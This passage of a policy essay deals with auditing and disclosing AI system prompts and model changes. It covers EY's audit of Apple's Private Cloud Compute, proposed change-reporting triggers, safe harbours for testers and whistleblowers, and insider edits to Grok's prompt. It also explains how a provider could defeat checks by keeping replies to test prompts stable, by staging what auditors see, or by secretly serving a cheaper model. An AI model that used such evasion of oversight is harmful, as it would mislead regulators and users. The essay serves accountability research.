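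When companies choose and pay their auditors, an auditor who wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient, even if the fee doesn't depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues compare this with the "rubber stamping" in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. Insurers, regulators or an industry-wide levy could pay instead, but there is little evidence on which arrangement works best. The field is also small, with probably only a few hundred people working full time on outside safety evaluations of the most advanced models.

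### Apple's audit of Private Cloud Compute

Apple already commissions and publishes a quarterly audit report on Private Cloud Compute (PCC), its attested AI service. Each report covers the previous 12 months and follows SOC 3, an accounting standard for giving a general audience an auditor's opinion on a company's internal controls.

The accounting firm EY examined how Apple prepares servers for PCC. Before a server can join the service, Apple checks that the server's hardware is genuine and untampered, and that its software matches an approved entry in the public log. Members of three Apple teams must take part in issuing the server's certificate. EY concluded that these controls were effective from May 2025 to April 2026.

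EY's opinion is valuable because it is independent evidence that Apple followed its own procedure for certifying machines, which users can't check for themselves. The three-team rule is also a good model for system prompts, since it prevents one employee from acting alone.

The audit covers much less than its title suggests. EY gives no opinion on the performance or integrity of Apple's AI services, so it doesn't vouch for the model, its instructions or its answers. It also didn't examine the three companies that provide physical security at some of the data centres. This omission is significant because some of the cheapest attacks on attestation require physical access to a server. Apple says it reviews those companies' own audit reports every year.

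The audit period ended before Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres in June 2026, and EY signed the report about eight weeks after the period closed. EY also warns that controls can fail and that past results may not hold in future. It wrote the report for Apple, certain security researchers and business customers, and anyone else must agree not to rely on it before reading it. An ordinary iPhone user can therefore take more confidence from the report but would have no claim against EY if it were wrong.

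### When should a company have to report a change?

Regulators often require companies to report "material" or "substantial" changes without defining those words. *Silent Updates*, whose scorecard found that no provider let outsiders link a safety report to the running system, proposes three more specific triggers:

| Trigger | Example | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model gains a dangerous ability, or refuses far fewer harmful requests | Evaluate the model again |
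| Drift | Replies to a large, fixed set of prompts change by more than a set amount | Update the documentation |
| Component | The company changes the system prompt, a filter, routing, tools or the computing power for each reply | Log the change within a fixed period |

The component trigger matters most for system prompts because it doesn't require proof that behaviour changed. It would have covered OpenAI's overnight edit to make ChatGPT less sycophantic and its cuts to GPT-5.2's thinking time. The drift trigger would be a useful backup for unintended changes. Anthropic's compiler fault of August 2025 altered some of Claude's replies without anyone editing a prompt or a filter, so a component log alone would probably not have recorded it.

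Companies could game the drift trigger by keeping replies to the test prompts stable while other replies changed. *Silent Updates* suggests rotating the prompts or letting approved outsiders use secret ones, but says neither would fully solve the problem. Its proposed thresholds are only examples, and someone would still have to decide which changes in behaviour matter.

The paper also proposes a legal safe harbour for people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or public oversight. The safe harbour would remove much of the legal uncertainty that companies' terms of service create. Testers would have to explain their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the provider within a fixed period. They should give notice only after the tests, because a provider that knew in advance could give them special treatment.

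Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, also recommend safe harbours for outside evaluators and protection for whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues would protect auditors only if they follow established good practice. A safe harbour would make testing safer for testers, but it would not make the results much more conclusive, because they still would not have an independent copy of a closed model.

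### Objections to mandatory disclosure

Companies may object that their prompts are trade secrets, since a long prompt can take months of testing and a competitor could copy it in seconds. This is a reasonable argument against publishing every word, but a much weaker one against showing the text to a regulator who must keep it confidential. Publishing may also do little competitive harm, since Anthropic has published core prompts for more than two years and is still among the field's leaders. Companies can also claim secrecy too readily, and Oxford Law Blogs (2025) identifies trade-secret claims as an obstacle to enforcing the AI Act.

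A more serious objection is that disclosure could help people misuse a model. If a prompt lists the signs of a fraudulent request, a fraudster can avoid them. The Code lets companies remove such details from public summaries while giving them to the AI Office. That seems a sensible compromise for rules that detect abuse. The risk of misuse would be a poor reason to hide an instruction about a company's owner or a user's right to complain, because that secrecy protects the company rather than the public.

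Frequent updates could also be a burden. xAI revised Grok's prompt several times in one week in July 2025, and a company may test dozens of versions at once. If each edit required a lawyer's review, engineers might delay urgent fixes. An automatic log would avoid most of this work, since the deployment software already has the new text. Evaluating a model again after every edit would take far more work, which is a good reason to require it only for large changes in capability. Audit costs are harder to reduce. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some small start-ups might cancel a product rather than pay for even a basic audit.

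### Mistakes, insiders and deception

Audits can find many mistakes, but often too late. OpenAI accidentally cut one of GPT-5.2's thinking-time settings for more than three weeks, and an annual audit would probably have found the error months after the company fixed it. A program that compares the live settings with the approved ones every hour would be more useful, and an auditor could check that the company runs one. Penalties add little here because a company already wants to fix such errors, and heavy fines for honest ones could discourage it from admitting them. The Commission can fine only intentional or negligent conduct, which reduces this risk.

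Audits are most useful against unauthorised changes by insiders, because the company has good reason to cooperate with the auditor. An auditor who examined xAI's access controls after the unauthorised edit of February 2025 could have found that one person could still change Grok's prompt alone. Requiring a second person's approval might then have prevented the edit in May. The threat of a fine for negligence gives managers a reason to require that approval before an incident. The same controls should cover tool descriptions, inserted text and model files, since an insider could change those instead.

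A provider that deceives is much harder to deal with. It can prepare what auditors see at the lower assurance levels, and a fine deters it only if it expects to be caught. For the company with a turnover of €10 billion, a 5% chance of the maximum fine is an expected cost of €15 million. Secretly serving a cheaper model could easily save more than that. Damage to its reputation would add to the cost, but only if someone discovered the deception.

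Employees may be the most likely to discover a false prompt or model, because running one for months would probably require several of them to keep quiet. Companies that sign the EU Code are expected not to retaliate against staff who report serious risks to the authorities. But the experts who led the drafting said that current whistleblower protections were limited, and asked the AI Office to create a dedicated channel for anonymous reports. Brundage and colleagues go further and propose rewards for whistleblowers at AAL-4. An engineer who knows that the live prompt differs from the published one could then give investigators the server's name and the date of the change, which would be far more useful than questioning the chatbot again.
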